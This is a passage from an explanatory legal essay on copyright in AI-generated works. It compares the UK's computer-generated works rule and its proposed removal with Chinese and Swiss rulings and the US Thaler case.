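He was right that Britain has a special rule for computer-generated works. Under section 9(1) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, an author is the person who creates a work, but under section 9(3), the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it. Copyright in such works lasts 50 years. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the author of a general-purpose AI system's output will usually be the person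 who typed the prompt.

The British rule names a person, not the machine, as the author. A person can own property, and the rule sets a term that does not depend on anyone's death, so it avoids the two biggest problems Millett found with machine authors. If it covered "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", Thaler would probably be the author and the copyright would last until 2062. The British Act is a useful model for Congress but poor support for Thaler's reading of the American one, because Parliament protected these works by writing a rule for them and Congress has not.

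Even in Britain, it is uncertain what the rule covers. A work must be original, which British courts now take to mean that it is the author's own intellectual creation and reflects the author's creative choices. A work with no human author can hardly meet that test. The UK government acknowledges this apparent contradiction and says no court has resolved it. It thinks a court would probably give the rule some effect, because Parliament clearly meant it to have one.

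The rule may not last. On March 18, 2026, sixteen days after the Supreme Court's refusal, the UK government proposed removing the protection for wholly computer-generated works unless evidence of its value emerges. It would keep copyright for work that people make with AI's help. In June 2026 the official text of the Act still contained section 9(3) and showed no outstanding changes to it. The law firm RPC's commentary, *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, called removal likely.

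The government's reasons also weaken Abbott's economic argument. The government observed that the United States and China attract more investment in AI than Britain, although neither has a specific rule protecting computer-generated works. A comparison of three countries proves little, since investment depends on many other things, but it does not support the claim that developers need this protection.

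Americans are not clearly at a disadvantage, either. Under the main copyright treaties, each country generally applies its own law to foreign works, so protection depends on where a company sells its pictures rather than where the company is from. A London company has no better claim to United States copyright in a machine-made picture than a New York company does, and the New York company can generally seek protection in Britain under British law.

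### What the Chinese courts decided

Abbott told the justices that China had recognized copyright in images "generated with Artificial Intelligence", but he did not say who the author was. In a brief supporting Thaler, Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues explained that Chinese law otherwise requires human authorship. In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court upheld copyright because the person who wrote the prompts had contributed enough intellectual and creative input. A court in Changshu reached a similar result in March 2025. In a footnote, they also cite a September 2025 report of a Chinese ruling against a user who had not shown enough creative input.

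On this account, Chinese courts consider the same question as Allen's case, whether someone who prompts an AI can be the author of its output, and sometimes decide it the way he wants. Their decisions conflict with the Copyright Office's view of prompts, but not with Millett's ruling. Thaler might well have lost in Beijing too, because he told the Office that his machine had worked autonomously.

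The brief's other example has the same difficulty. In June 2025 a Swiss court considered a patent application for an invention by Thaler's DABUS system. It recognized Thaler as the inventor because he had supplied the data, trained the system and seen the value of its output. As in the Indian copyright case, the credit went to the person rather than the machine.

### Whether Congress has acted

Millett wrote that if the human-authorship requirement ever discouraged original work, "that would be a policy argument for Congress to address". Congress had not changed the Copyright Act's rules on authorship by the time the Supreme Court refused to hear the case. The UK government's March 2026 report still lists the United States among countries with no special protection for computer-generated works.

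If Congress added machines to a definition of "author," it would also have to say who owns the copyright and how long it lasts, as Parliament did in 1988. A court might then have to decide the constitutional question that Millett left open.

According to Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues, Arkansas has passed a law recognizing that a person who prompts an AI system owns its original output. They urged the federal government to do the same. A state cannot change who counts as an author under a federal statute, so an Arkansas user still has to satisfy the Copyright Act before suing anyone for copyright infringement.
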